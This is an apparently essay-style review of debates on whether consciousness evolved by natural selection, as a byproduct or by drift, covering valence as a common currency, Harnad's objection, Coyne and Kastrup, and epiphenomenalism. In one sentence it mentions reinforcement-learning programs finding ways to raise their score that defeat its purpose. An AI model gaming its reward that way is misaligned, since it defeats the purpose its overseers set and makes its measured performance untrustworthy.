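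Holding a very hot plate can involve all three forms of consciousness. Basic arousal makes a person want to drop it at once. General alertness lets the person keep holding it to avoid burning someone else or losing a job. A person with reflexive consciousness might even keep holding it to impress people with how much pain he can stand.

Newen and Montemayor base their claim that basic arousal is separate and old partly on children born without a cerebral cortex, who still show what looks like comfort and distress. In another study, experimenters electrically stimulated part of the thalamus, deep in the brain, in anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys woke and reacted to painful stimuli but couldn't do tasks that required attention, and they became unresponsive again as soon as the current stopped. This is good evidence that brains have a state between unconsciousness and normal wakefulness.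 It is natural to infer that the monkeys felt pain, but their reactions don't prove it.

Newen and Montemayor say that pain is still useful after a reflex has pulled the hand off a hot stove. In their view, it keeps the hand away, makes the person rest it while it heals, and teaches the person, often after a single experience, to avoid whatever hurts, including things no ancestor encountered. They concede that an unfelt mechanism could in principle raise the alarm. But they think an agent who felt nothing would have no reason to avoid touching the stove again, and they cite people born unable to feel pain, who rarely live long.

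Those people are not a clean test, because in the inherited condition that Newen and Montemayor cite, the nerve fibres that carry pain signals fail to develop, so the brain gets little information about the injury. Pain asymbolia, which Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) discuss in *The value of consciousness*, is a better test. People with this condition, usually after damage to particular areas of the brain, can say where an injury is but no longer care about it, and they don't protect themselves even when it could do lasting harm. They have the information about the injury without the unpleasantness. But the damage may have destroyed both the unpleasantness and some unfelt processing that would normally have made them act. Block raised the same difficulty about patients who lack both the feeling of seeing something and access to it.

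### Feelings as a measure of value

An animal that is thirsty, hungry and in sight of a predator has to choose what to do. It could follow a fixed rule, such as always running from predators, or a habit. A more flexible way to choose is to use what *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes as a common currency, a single scale that represents how good or bad each option is and how much better one is than another. With such a scale, the animal can weigh a drink against the risk of being caught. Rats do something like this when they put up with cold to get tastier food.

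The philosopher Walter Veit thinks that pleasure and pain are that scale. He calls valence a "common currency for action selection" (quoted by Mikhalevich), and it roughly reflects how much each possible action would help the animal survive and reproduce. Like Ginsburg and Jablonka, Veit places the origin of consciousness in the Cambrian, but for a different reason. Animals began to face many more trade-offs as they moved about, hunted and fled, and he calls the difficulty of handling these "pathological complexity". He thinks that an animal that can evaluate its options by how they feel may already be conscious, and that requiring unlimited associative learning is too strict. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that felt evaluation needs the whole package of abilities on their list.

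The definition of a common currency doesn't mention feeling, however. A brain could in principle represent the value of each option by how fast certain cells fire, without the animal liking or disliking anything. The philosopher Christian de Weerd raises a related worry, that evolutionary evidence doesn't let us tell conscious from unconscious processing. Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, answers that he can also use human experiments, just as biologists who study how eyes evolved can study human eyes. That is reasonable, but it means we have to rely on the experiments to distinguish felt from unfelt valuing, because Cambrian fossils can't show the difference. *How to Live in the Moment* reaches much the same conclusion, that we have to test claims about the function of consciousness mainly on humans and other living animals.

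The psychologist Axel Cleeremans and the neuroscientist Catherine Tallon-Baudry also begin from valence, but they are more interested in what happens after an animal starts to care about its feelings. In a 2022 paper they suggested that experience might be "a mental currency of sorts" that lets us compare very different experiences, according to Closer To Truth's *Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's Functional Value*. They developed the idea with Moncoucy and Dołęga in the 2025 paper, which opens with Dennett's question of how nature got from creatures that act for reasons to creatures that have reasons. A moth flies toward a scent for a reason, since moths that did so left offspring, but it doesn't have that reason in the way that a person who crosses town for a good meal has hers.

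Moncoucy and her co-authors argue that feelings stand in for fitness, which no animal can observe in itself because it depends on things like the make-up of the next generation. The unpleasantness of thirst signals to an animal that its body is in a bad state and pushes it to act, and the same signals then feed into learning and planning. Eventually the feelings become goals in themselves, as when people keep eating sugar after it has stopped doing them any good, or bungee jump for the thrill. The authors compare this with Goodhart's law in economics, often put as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that consciousness began as an adaptation and became something of a runaway process, which can now work against the interests it evolved to serve.

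Moncoucy and her co-authors also use this to argue that feelings are not a mere byproduct. They say that when we chase a pleasant experience, we are after the experience itself, and few people are trying to stimulate their opioid receptors. This is true, but it doesn't establish much about causes. A person can want water without wanting H2O, and she still drinks H2O. If pleasure is a brain process, we chase that process and it moves us. If pleasure is something extra that the process gives off, the process could still cause the wanting and the chasing by itself. Pursuing a signal in place of what it stood for also doesn't prove that anyone feels the signal. Moncoucy and her co-authors contrast feeling animals with simple reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour to raise a score and that, they think, care about nothing. Yet even these programs sometimes find ways of raising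 the score that defeat its purpose.

### Whether feeling was the only way

Jablonka and Ginsburg come closest to what Robinson and his co-authors call the strong reading, that nothing could do the relevant job without consciousness. They hold that some of the patterns in living nature are inconceivable without conscious choosers. The others mostly accept the weak reading, that animals like us need consciousness to do the job. Newen and Montemayor grant that unfelt alarms are possible. Moncoucy and her co-authors grant that unfelt versions of all the abilities they discuss are logically possible, but think these would have needed a different evolutionary history from ours. Nichols and Grantham draw an analogy with people who have lost the use of their hands and learn to grasp with their toes, which doesn't show that thumbs evolved for something other than grasping.

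Which reading someone can accept depends partly on their theory of what feeling is. A functionalist must accept a version of the strong reading, because functionalism implies that anything in a state that does everything pain does is in pain. An identity theorist can accept the weak reading, because they take pain to be a particular process, and a different process might do the same job without being pain.

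The strong reading would answer the puzzle, but a single system that did the whole job without feeling would refute it, and if Humphrey is right, most animals are examples. The weak reading is safer but harder to test. Fitch and colleagues say it is enough if consciousness worked better, on average and in the long run, than unconscious variants of the same processing. Nobody has observed this competition between animals or found traces of it. For a physicalist, two animals that differ in whether they feel must also differ in their brains. Selection would therefore have favoured a whole arrangement of nerve cells, and a critic can always say that the feeling was only a by-product.

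### Harnad's objection

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad criticised the whole approach in *Pondering “consciousness”*, a blog post written with ChatGPT. He was responding to the Royal Society issue that included papers by Jablonka and Ginsburg, Newen and Montemayor, and Cleeremans's group. Harnad separates the question of which species feel, which we can study only through what they do, from the question of how and why the things that animals detect and react to are "not only detected and reacted-to but felt". He argues that nearly every contributor answers a question about what animals do and takes feeling for granted. He asks why flexible learning should feel like anything, even if it is useful, and why signals of value that may guide behaviour should be pleasant or unpleasant. He also asks what "mental" adds to "mental selection", and why "internal selection" wouldn't do.

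Fitch and colleagues, who edited the issue, had anticipated something like this when they argued that a zombie without pain would burn itself again. They also compare consciousness with life, which people thought no material process could explain until biologists explained it piece by piece. Harnad can resist this comparison, because what puzzled people about life was how matter could grow, repair itself and reproduce, which are all things organisms do. He thinks feeling is what remains to be explained after we have explained everything organisms do.

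A better answer is that Harnad expects natural selection to explain how a trait is physically possible, which it doesn't do for any trait. Selection explains why a trait spread once some animals had it. Darwin could explain many adaptations without knowing how inheritance worked. Someone can therefore argue that pain spread because it made animals protect their wounds, and leave it to neuroscientists and philosophers to explain how nerve cells produce pain.

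This answer still assumes that pain causes animals to protect their wounds, rather than merely accompanying that behavior. We can watch a kidney filter blood, but for pain we need identity theory or something like it to infer what the feeling does from what the brain process does, and the evolutionary accounts rely on philosophy for that step. A dualist could accept everything Ginsburg and Jablonka say about learning, including when it evolved and in which animals, and still hold that the feeling accompanies learning but has no effect.

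## The view that consciousness is a byproduct or an accident

Kastrup argued that natural selection cannot favour something that has no effects, and concluded that consciousness cannot have evolved. Coyne replied on Why Evolution Is True that this doesn't follow, because selection is only one of the causes of evolution. A trait can also evolve as a byproduct or spread by drift. In small populations, where chance matters more, even a harmful trait can spread, and Coyne thinks this is probably why some of them have high rates of genetic disease.

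According to Coyne, many scientists suspect that consciousness is a byproduct that appears once a nervous system becomes complicated enough. He compares it with chess and advanced mathematics, which humans can do because our ancestors' brains grew for other reasons. Coyne doesn't claim that consciousness is a byproduct, and he thinks we may never find out. But he is sure that it depends on the brain, and since the brain evolved, he concludes that consciousness evolved too, whether or not selection favored it.

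Two years earlier, Coyne had seemed less comfortable with the idea. In *a new hypothesis about consciousness* (2018), a post on the same blog, he discussed Oakley and Halligan's proposal that the brain does its useful work outside awareness and that consciousness is a spandrel. He found this intriguing but asked why any of that work should reach awareness, and doubted that Oakley and Halligan could explain it. His question applies equally to his own reply to Kastrup. We know that blood is red because the part of haemoglobin that binds oxygen absorbs mostly blue and green light. We can also see roughly how memory and foresight make chess possible, but nobody can explain in this way why a complicated nervous system should feel anything.

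### Blind spots and white horns

The fullest defence of the idea is a 2015 paper by Robinson, Maley and Piccinini. Their By-product or Accident View holds that complex brains were useful to our ancestors, and that consciousness either comes with such brains or arose by chance. If so, there is no need to look for a function of consciousness.

One of their examples is the blind spot. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres that carry signals from the retina run toward the inside of the eye and then leave through a hole in the retina, where we see nothing. The blind spot has no benefit and exists because the fibres have to get out somewhere.

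The direction of the fibres is a more awkward example, because it may not be an accident. Biologists long thought it was an unfortunate accident that the fibres run inward, but according to Robinson and his co-authors, the newer consensus is that this layout has a use. It puts certain light-sensitive cells, which set the body's daily rhythm and control pupil size, nearer to the light than the rods and cones, which would otherwise absorb the light those cells need. They mention the older opinion only to illustrate what an accident would be, but it also shows how easily people can mistake a useful trait for an accident when they don't know enough about it.

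They distinguish two kinds of byproduct. A necessary byproduct has to accompany the useful trait, given the biology of the species, while an accidental byproduct merely happens to accompany it. They imagine a species that evolves bright white horns. The horns are useful, but their whiteness makes the animals easier for predators to see. If the whiteness is an accidental byproduct, animals with darker horns will eventually appear and leave more young, and the white horns will disappear. If it is a necessary byproduct, because horns can only be made of white material or because the genes that produce the horns also make them white, it will last as long as the horns do more good than the whiteness does harm.

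This distinction helps answer Veit's objection that selection would have removed consciousness if it had no benefit. Selection tends to remove a useless trait if the trait reduces fitness and animals can do without it. Nobody knows how much, if at all, consciousness reduces fitness, and animals can't lose a necessary byproduct without also losing something useful. The blind spot impairs vision, yet vertebrates have had it for hundreds of millions of years. Veit's objection is stronger against the view that consciousness is an accidental byproduct that uses energy.

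Some kinds of feeling may do harm and persist anyway. Robinson and his co-authors cite Kenneth Sufka's argument that chronic pain is a harmful byproduct of two useful things, ordinary pain and the nervous system's ability to change.

### When to call a trait a byproduct

One might suspect that biologists call a trait a byproduct whenever they can't think of a use for it. To avoid this, Robinson and his co-authors propose three conditions:

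1. The trait isn't so harmful overall that selection would have removed it.
2. Nobody can point to both an obvious use for the trait and a plausible way in which selection could have produced it.
3. Somebody has at least a hypothesis about what the trait is a byproduct of.

They think consciousness meets all three criteria. It seems to have existed for a long time without doing serious harm, and there is no agreement about its use or how selection could have produced it. They suggest it may be a byproduct of the brain's organisation.

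Almost any trait that has lasted will meet the harmlessness condition. Whether a trait meets the condition about obvious uses depends on how much biologists know. The shark's ampullae of Lorenzini would have met it until someone discovered that they locate prey, though they were adaptations all along. So these conditions make the byproduct view reasonable to consider, but they give us little reason to believe it.

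The byproduct view would be stronger with a good hypothesis about what consciousness is a byproduct of. Robinson and his co-authors suggest that, as a matter of natural law, any system may be conscious if it has enough closely connected parts or processes information powerfully enough. Veit reports that Daichi Suzuki treats consciousness as something like a byproduct of the way brains make predictions. Blackmore and Troscianko describe a group of theories on which consciousness has no function of its own but inevitably accompanies other capacities that evolved. But if it is inevitable because consciousness simply is those capacities at work, "byproduct" is a misleading word.

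The appeal to natural law is awkward for physicalists. If the law doesn't follow from the rest of physics, it is the sort of law that dualists believe in. Piccinini says in an online discussion of a draft of *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* that he is a physicalist. He therefore needs feeling to follow from how the brain works, as the sound of a heartbeat follows from the closing of the heart's valves. Nobody has shown that it does, including the physicalists among the adaptationists, so this isn't a reason to prefer adaptationism.

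### Byproducts that have effects

A byproduct can still have effects, as the colour of the cortex does when it reflects light, and some byproducts even become useful. Farber, reviewing Flanagan's book in *Dreaming Souls by Owen Flanagan*, notes that selection favoured hearts that pumped blood efficiently and arguably never favoured the noise they make, yet doctors use the noise to diagnose disease. Similarly, feelings could influence what we do even if they never helped our ancestors have more offspring.

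The byproduct view has an advantage over epiphenomenalism because it allows feelings to influence speech, which would explain why people have words for them. An epiphenomenalist has to say that we would have talked about pain in the same way even if nothing had ever hurt.

If feelings have effects, it is hard to believe that none of those effects mattered to our ancestors. If pain can make someone write a poem, it could presumably also make someone keep weight off a broken ankle. People who think consciousness is a byproduct or an accident must also explain why pleasures mostly go with what helps us survive and pains with what harms us.

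Polger and Flanagan (2002), in *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism*, use the term "etiological epiphenomenalism", where "etiological" means relating to causal history, for the denial that consciousness is an adaptation. Robinson and his co-authors point out that Polger and Flanagan later define the term differently, so that consciousness must have physical effects, though not ones that selection favoured. The later definition makes etiological epiphenomenalism incompatible with ordinary epiphenomenalism.

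Polger and Flanagan hold a milder view than Robinson and his co-authors. They still think that nobody has given a credible account of consciousness as an adaptation. But they say that since consciousness looks well adapted, we must start by assuming that selection favoured it. They also allow the answer to differ between kinds of consciousness. Conscious vision could be an adaptation even if dreaming is not, and dreams could have effects without being adaptations.

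Flanagan (2000), in *Dreaming is not an adaptation*, concludes that sleep is almost certainly an adaptation but dreaming isn't. In *Dreaming Souls* he explains dreams as a byproduct of two adaptations, sleep and consciousness. Selection favoured a cycle of sleep stages and at least some of the capacities we call consciousness, and a conscious brain dreams when it goes through that cycle. The American Scientist reviewer (2000) thinks there is good evidence for this account but finds many of the book's empirical conclusions questionable.

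The biologist Francis Crick and the sleep researcher J. Allan Hobson had already suggested that the brain activity behind dreams tidies up or strengthens memories, while the experience of dreaming is a side effect. Flanagan agrees about the experience but thinks the brain activity has no such use. According to Farber, he defends this claim in only a few sentences and never discusses studies linking dreams to learning in animals. After practicing in a maze, rats seem to replay the same neural patterns in their sleep. If this replay helps them remember the maze, Flanagan is wrong about the brain activity. He could still be right about the experience, because the recordings don't show whether the rats felt anything or whether feeling it helped them.

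### Which theories of mind lead to the view

Robinson and his co-authors claim that several theories of mind, combined with some plausible premises, imply that consciousness is a byproduct or an accident. They assume that every biological trait is an adaptation, a byproduct or an accident, and that selection can't favour a property without physical effects. On these assumptions, epiphenomenalists, who think consciousness has no physical effects, must say that it is a byproduct or an accident. The philosopher Frank Jackson, for example, compared consciousness to the weight of a polar bear's coat, which is a byproduct of selection for warmth.

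The other theories need further premises:

| Theory | Relation to the view | Further premises |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | Leads to it | None |
| Property dualism: feelings are nonphysical properties | Leads to it | Causal closure and exclusion |
| Nonreductive physicalism: feelings are physical, but distinct from the basic physical properties | Some versions lead to it | Causal closure and exclusion |
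| Functionalism | Some versions lead to it | An unconscious organism could perform every biological function that a conscious one performs |
| Functionalism that defines mental states by their biological usefulness | Rules it out | None |
| Identity theory | Allows it | Not applicable |
| The philosopher John Heil's view that every basic property is both a quality and a power | Allows it | Not applicable |

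Robinson and his co-authors also say that their view is compatible with every theory of mind, but this is too strong, because they admit that one kind of functionalism rules it out. They add that if someone refuted the view, the theories that lead to it would have to be rejected too. A physicalist or a functionalist would probably give up one of the added premises rather than the theory itself.

The premises meant for physicalists are especially doubtful. If the exclusion argument shows that feelings have no effects, it also shows that the heart's pumping has none. Robinson and his co-authors apply the argument to every "higher-level" property, so they would have to deny that many ordinary biological traits are adaptations.

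The argument for functionalists also has a problem. In the discussion of the draft of *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, a commenter named Ben pointed out that it conflicts with functionalism, which implies that an organism functionally the same as us would be conscious. A functionalist who accepts that such an organism might be unconscious is making an exception for consciousness.

Ben also objected that hearts have a function even though something else could circulate the blood. Maley replied that removing a person's heart would stop the blood, whereas he and his co-authors suppose that removing consciousness would leave everything else working. He admitted that this was an empirical question. He added that consciousness might be like the sound of the heart, because the sound doesn't move the blood even though we can't remove the sound without stopping the circulation.

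The comparison with the sound of the heart is good because it shows that consciousness could be a byproduct even if people always lost abilities when they lost consciousness. During certain epileptic seizures, for instance, people seem able to drive or play the piano without awareness but not to make new plans. Robinson and his co-authors count this as tentative evidence against their view, though they say the seizures may simply disrupt both consciousness and planning.

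Another commenter, Eric Thomson, said he thought of a toothache as a complicated process in the brain, without which he would not complain about the tooth or go to the dentist. Maley replied by imagining two organisms that behave the same way after injury, although only one feels pain. He thought selection could not favour the experience itself. But if physicalism is true, the organism's pain may be the same process that leads it to protect itself. In that case its pain is useful, even if the other organism manages equally well without any.

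A physicalist who calls pain a byproduct therefore has to make a claim about the brain, for example that the process that makes us protect a wound also sets off a second process, and only the second one hurts. This could be true, but our ability to imagine a pain system that isn't felt doesn't make it likely.

### The odds of an accident

The accident version is easier to test, because population geneticists have worked out how often a gene variant spreads through a whole population by drift. Geneticists often model the drift of human genes with a population of about 10,000, which has 20,000 copies of each gene because each person has two. In the long run, all the copies in the population will descend from one of these. A new variant that doesn't affect survival or reproduction has the same chance as any other copy of being that one, which is 1 in 20,000.

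If each copy of the variant gives its owner a 1 per cent advantage in leaving offspring, its chance of becoming universal is about twice that advantage, or 1 in 50. Such a variant usually disappears too, because its first few owners may happen not to pass it on, but its chance of becoming universal is 400 times that of a useless variant.

Neutral variants often become universal because there are so many of them, but a trait that needs *particular* changes is much less likely to become universal by chance. Suppose that a certain mutation occurs once in every 100 million gene copies passed on, which is roughly the human rate for a single letter of DNA. In our population it will appear about once in 5,000 generations. If it gives a 1 per cent advantage, it will take about 250,000 generations on average for one that eventually becomes universal to appear, which is about the number of generations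 since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If the mutation is neutral, it will take about 100 million generations.

If a trait needs five such changes and each occurs only once, the chance that drift alone makes all five universal is about 1 in 3 billion trillion. If each change gave a 1 per cent advantage by itself, the chance would be about 1 in 300 million. Both probabilities are too low, because mutations recur and many different mutations might have produced the same trait. The ratio between them matters more here, and it grows by a factor of 400 with each additional change.

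A trait that depends on many genes but does nothing is also unlikely to last. Selection doesn't remove the mutations that damage it, so they can spread like any other neutral variant. Our primate ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C in this way, presumably because they got plenty from their food. If consciousness has existed since the Cambrian, it is very hard to see how it could have survived by luck in so many species.

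Whether consciousness could have spread by genetic drift depends on how many genetic changes it required, which nobody knows. If one or two small changes were enough to make an already complex brain conscious, drift could have spread them, especially if many different changes would have worked. A neutral variant can also spread because it is close to a useful one on the same chromosome. But the more we explain consciousness by the complexity the brain already had, the closer we come to saying that it is a byproduct of the brain.

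A new variant is more likely to spread to everyone in a small population. In a population of 100, a neutral variant has a 1 in 200 chance of doing so, and one with a 1 per cent disadvantage has a chance of about 1 in 2,650. In a population of 10,000, the harmful variant has practically no chance. So Coyne's suggestion that a trait can spread against selection holds only for small populations or very slight harms.

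Robinson and his co-authors draw an odd conclusion from the accident version, which is that some people may not be conscious. If consciousness spread by drift, like eye colour on their account, nothing guarantees that it reached everyone. The people without it would do everything that matters for survival and reproduction. They might differ from the rest of us only in biologically useless ways, perhaps in how they talk about their experiences. (They might be baffled by philosophers who talk about what it is like to see red. Some people are, but there are less drastic explanations.)

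The conclusion doesn't follow if consciousness is a necessary byproduct of brains like ours, because everyone with such a brain would then be conscious. It is also less likely if consciousness is old. In a population of 10,000, a neutral variant that becomes universal takes about 40,000 generations on average to do so, or about a million years for humans. If consciousness is older than that and depends on a single neutral variant, everyone probably has it by now, except people in whom a later mutation has damaged it. Boutwell (2018), in *On variability & human consciousness*, suggests, more modestly, that inherited differences in brain structure may lead to differences in consciousness between people. They could differ in what or how much they feel even if all of them feel something.

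### Kastrup's rejoinders

Kastrup answered Coyne on his own blog, beginning with the claim that Coyne had admitted that consciousness is useless if physicalism is true. Coyne had said only that it might not have been selected for, and had also suggested ways in which pleasure and pain could be adaptations.

Kastrup then cast doubt on spandrels in general, citing Ian Kluge's complaint that every example of a spandrel does serve a function because it is necessary to achieve something. Kluge is right that the spaces between the arches in St Mark's are unavoidable if one wants a dome on round arches, but they may still not help to hold up the dome.

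His main reply is that consciousness is too remarkable to be incidental. He can accept that something trivial and easy to produce might be a byproduct, but he finds the production of experience from unconscious matter "nothing short of fantastic". He argues that physicalists appeal to the brain's enormous complexity to explain how it produces experience, so they can't also say that something requiring so much complexity is merely a byproduct.

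Robinson and his co-authors consider a similar worry. The most striking features of animals, such as the elephant's trunk and the giraffe's neck, are adaptations, so we might expect the most striking feature of the mind to be one too. They reply that something can matter to us without being an adaptation. Many people love watching films, but natural selection didn't favour us for it. They also speculate that our sense that consciousness is important may be a side effect of being conscious.

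I think Kastrup also confuses two ways of being remarkable. A trunk is remarkable because it has many parts that work together, which rarely happens by luck, while consciousness is remarkable because nobody understands how matter could produce it. Something can be very hard to explain without having many parts of its own, so we can't infer from the mystery of consciousness whether selection favoured it.

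Kastrup expects physicalists to answer that brains became complex because selection favoured intelligence, and that consciousness came along with the complexity. He replies that the complexity an animal needs to process information may not be the kind that produces experience. In his interview with Mind Matters News, he presents physicalists with a dilemma. If consciousness needs a great deal of complexity of its own, they can't explain why that complexity evolved. If it needs little, their position moves towards panpsychism or idealism.

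At least one scientific theory of consciousness, integrated information theory, supports the claim that these two kinds of complexity need not occur together. According to the theory, whether a system is conscious depends on how its parts affect one another, not just on how it responds. *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution* describes a network whose signals run in only one direction. The network responds to every input exactly as a conscious system does, but the theory implies that it is not conscious.

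But the two kinds of complexity may still go together in animals. A network with loops can reuse the same cells at each step of a task, while a one-way network needs new cells for each step. Animals have limited room and energy for nerve cells, so selection should favour loops. The theory linking loops to consciousness is disputed, but if it is right, selection for intelligence could have produced consciousness without favouring experience for its own sake.

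The other half of the dilemma is weaker, because something can need few ingredients and still be rare. Fire needs only fuel, oxygen and heat, yet it is absent from most places. Consciousness could likewise arise easily from nerve cells that work in a certain way and be absent everywhere else. Kastrup has a better case against Coyne in particular, who wrote that any sensation involves experience, even in bacteria. This doesn't fit well with the idea that consciousness appears only when a nervous system becomes complex enough.

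Finally, Kastrup argues that if something as remarkable as consciousness can be a byproduct, then anything can evolve, useful or not, and evolutionary theory can't be falsified. But biologists who allow for byproducts and drift don't say that anything can evolve. If they found an organ as complex as the eye that had its own genes and used a lot of energy but had never benefited any animal, they would have a serious problem, because drift is very unlikely to build or keep such an organ. They can also test whether a particular trait is a byproduct, as von Cramon-Taubadel and her colleagues did with the human chin.

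Kastrup's complaint has more force against the claim that *consciousness* is a byproduct. Researchers could measure how chins and jaws vary together across species, but they can't yet measure consciousness that way. Mikhalevich calls this the measurement problem, and it affects every evolutionary explanation of consciousness, including the claim that it is an adaptation. To test the byproduct view, researchers would first have to identify which feature of the brain consciousness comes with, and then find out whether animals with that feature gain anything from consciousness itself.

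## What dualists say about a consciousness that evolved

No physicalist has yet shown how feeling follows from the workings of the brain, and dualists think none ever will. Many dualists hold that certain brain processes give rise to feelings by a separate law of nature, which scientists could find only by observation. Such a law would have held before there were any animals, and feelings would have appeared when brains of the right kind evolved. Epiphenomenalists add that feelings have no effect on the brain, so selection cannot have favoured them. Interactionists think feelings do affect the brain and may have spread for that reason.

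### The steam whistle and the polar bear

Thomas Huxley, the biologist who did most to defend Darwin in public, was an epiphenomenalist. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), he compared the consciousness of animals to a locomotive's whistle, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing it. He thought the same was true of people, and called us "conscious automata".

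Huxley's evidence came from animals and people with brain damage. A frog that has lost the front part of its brain still croaks whenever somebody strokes a certain part of its back. Huxley also described a former sergeant with a brain injury who, in one of his abnormal states, began writing to his general. A doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, and the man carried on writing on the next one. At the end he read through a page that was blank except for his signature and made corrections where the missing words would have been. Huxley suspected that the man felt nothing, but admitted that nobody could prove it.

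Such cases show at most that complicated behaviour can happen without consciousness. It doesn't follow that consciousness does nothing when it is present, just as the existence of mechanical pumps doesn't show that the heart does nothing.

Neuroscience offers better support. The philosopher William Robinson (not the Robinson who wrote with Maley and Piccinini) has defended epiphenomenalism for decades. His *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally* (2003) traces an action back from the muscles. They contract because nerve endings release a chemical when an electrical pulse arrives. The pulse travels because ions cross the cell membrane through gates that open only under particular conditions. Robinson finds it unbelievable that anything could bypass this machinery, or that the pink of an afterimage is the same property as a ratio of firing rates. If he is right about both, and our actions don't routinely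 have two sufficient causes, the pink does nothing. Robinson presents this as the natural conclusion for someone who knows the science, not a last resort.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests treating experience as a basic property, with its own laws linking it to the brain, much as nineteenth-century physicists did with electric charge when they couldn't explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms. One law he proposes is that any two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same experiences, whether they consist of nerve cells or silicon chips. He is reluctant to call himself an epiphenomenalist. According to Braddock, in *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, he describes his view as epiphenomenalist "to a first approximation" and leaves open whether a better theory of causation would give experience some role.

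The simplest evolutionary objection to all this is that useless traits disappear. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, answered it with the polar bear. A thick coat helps the bear survive because it is warm, but it is also heavy, which slows the bear down. Bears have heavy coats anyway, because before modern insulation there was no other way to be warm. Jackson concluded that Darwin's theory leads us to expect only that an evolved trait either helps survival or comes with something that does. (He left out drift.)

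A feeling with no physical effects is even less exposed to selection than a heavy coat. Selection would favour a lighter coat if one appeared, but such a feeling can't affect an animal's survival or reproduction. It also couldn't decay as the lateral line did in the hagfish that live in clay, because the only genes responsible for it are those that build the brain process behind it, and selection preserves those genes because the process is useful. The feeling could disappear only if another process took over the same job and, under the laws linking brain processes to feelings, happened to be unfelt.

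The comparison is also weaker because no special law is needed to explain why fur is heavy, whereas the dualist has to treat the link between brain and feeling as a basic fact. The reply also works less well against William James's point that pleasures mostly go with what helps us. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, thinks the reply misses the strongest form of James's argument, and Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, grants that the argument "remains formidable".

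### Talking about feelings that do nothing

In *Consciousness does not cause your actions*, Yetter-Chappell calls it an illusion that hunger makes people buy food and pain makes them yelp, however obvious this seems. Jackson explained how such an illusion could arise. In a Western, Lee Marvin's fist crosses the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back, but the image of the fist doesn't move the image of the head. The projector and the film produce both. Similarly, a single brain event might produce both the pain and the yelp.

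A harder problem arises when people talk about their feelings. Suppose someone who has burned a hand says "That hurts". Speaking takes muscles, so if epiphenomenalism is true, the pain does not help cause the words. It then seems that the person would have said them even without the pain, which would make the remark worthless as evidence of it. The same goes for everything epiphenomenalists have written in defence of their view. Robinson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), regards this as the most powerful reason to reject epiphenomenalism, which he accepts.

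Robinson replies that a remark can be reliable without being caused by what it reports. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm although it doesn't cause one, because low pressure causes both. On the epiphenomenalist's account, one brain event causes the pain and also starts a chain of further brain events that ends in the remark. Without the pain, that brain event would not have occurred, and so neither would the remark. On the interactionist's account, the pain itself starts the chain. In both cases the chain has several steps, and nothing about the later ones shows how it began. Robinson therefore asks why the remark should express knowledge if the pain started the chain but not if the pain's cause did.

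Whether the person would have said "That hurts" without the pain therefore depends on what we imagine changing. If we keep the laws that link brains to feelings, removing the pain means removing its cause, and the person says nothing. If we remove the laws instead, the person says the same words but feels nothing. Robinson thinks only the first case matters for knowledge.

Michael Pauen asked how an epiphenomenalist could know that there are laws linking brain states to feelings. Even if we know what we are feeling now, evidence for a law has to include past cases, which we know through memory. If memories are traces in the brain, a brain that had never given rise to a feeling could contain exactly the same ones. Chalmers holds that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that this acquaintance, which is not a causal relation, justifies our beliefs about them. That may justify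 beliefs about present experiences, but it doesn't obviously justify beliefs about past ones.

Jackson eventually gave up dualism. He had once used a similar argument about other people's minds. A report in *The Times* that Spurs won is good evidence that *The Telegraph* reported it too, although neither paper copies the other. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he points out that we know this only because newspapers have affected us in the past and we have learned how they work. Inert feelings have never affected us, so we can't have learned about them in the same way. He now thinks we should believe no more about our experiences than we need to explain how we came to hold those beliefs. He says that explanation is purely physical, so we have no reason to believe in anything nonphysical.

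An epiphenomenalist could say that feelings affect other mental states. In his 1982 paper, Jackson denied only that they affect the physical world, and left this possibility open. Baysan, who is not an epiphenomenalist, uses it in *Rejecting Epiphobia* to argue that we could still know our own feelings, since the redness of an experience might cause a person to be aware of it. But for an epiphenomenalist, that awareness couldn't cause the person to say "I see red", because the redness would then have a physical effect.

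Even if Robinson is right about knowledge, he still has to explain why we talk about feelings at all. Part of his answer is that children learn words like "red" by hearing adults use them when red things are around. The word becomes linked to a kind of brain event that also causes a certain kind of sensation, so people who report seeing red normally have the kind of sensation that red things cause in them. This accounts well for ordinary reports, but it doesn't explain why people also insist that their experiences have a felt side that nobody could work out from a description of nerve cells. If epiphenomenalism is true, there is a complete explanation of this insistence that doesn't mention the felt side. An illusionist can accept the whole explanation and deny that the felt side exists. The epiphenomenalist can reply only by appealing to her own experience, which, on her own theory, doesn't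 cause her reply.

*Self-Stultification Objection* tries to shift the burden of proof back to Robinson, while Strøm-Hansen (2021) defends him in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*. Robinson's reply seems to show that epiphenomenalists can claim to know what they feel if the laws they propose exist, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe in those laws.

### Feelings that act on the brain

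Interactionists can easily explain talk about experience, since on their view people say that something hurts because it does. The best-known modern defence is *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), by the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles. In the part headed *Epiphenomenalism*, Popper argues that Huxley's view conflicts with Darwin's. He says that selection is the only known theory that could explain how minds evolved, and that it explains traits by their effects on physical survival. He concludes that if selection explains minds, minds must help animals survive. Popper called this argument "decisive", but it assumes that selection favoured consciousness itself and not only the brain processes that cause it. Jackson uses his polar bear example to challenge that assumption.

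Popper compares the mind to an organ that controls the body, alongside the immune system, the hormones and the nervous system. An intelligent animal acts on expectations. It compares the likely results of several possible moves, prefers one and decides, and Popper suggests that emotions may have arisen this way. On his account, early humans who used language better would have done better in life, which led to richer languages and to minds that could use them. He holds that a reader is moved by a book's content, but that an epiphenomenalist has to treat the experience of reading as irrelevant.

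Popper describes well why planning is useful. But the benefits all seem to belong to access consciousness, and he gives no reason why a brain couldn't compare moves by itself. An interactionist needs to identify something that consciousness does and the brain can't do alone.

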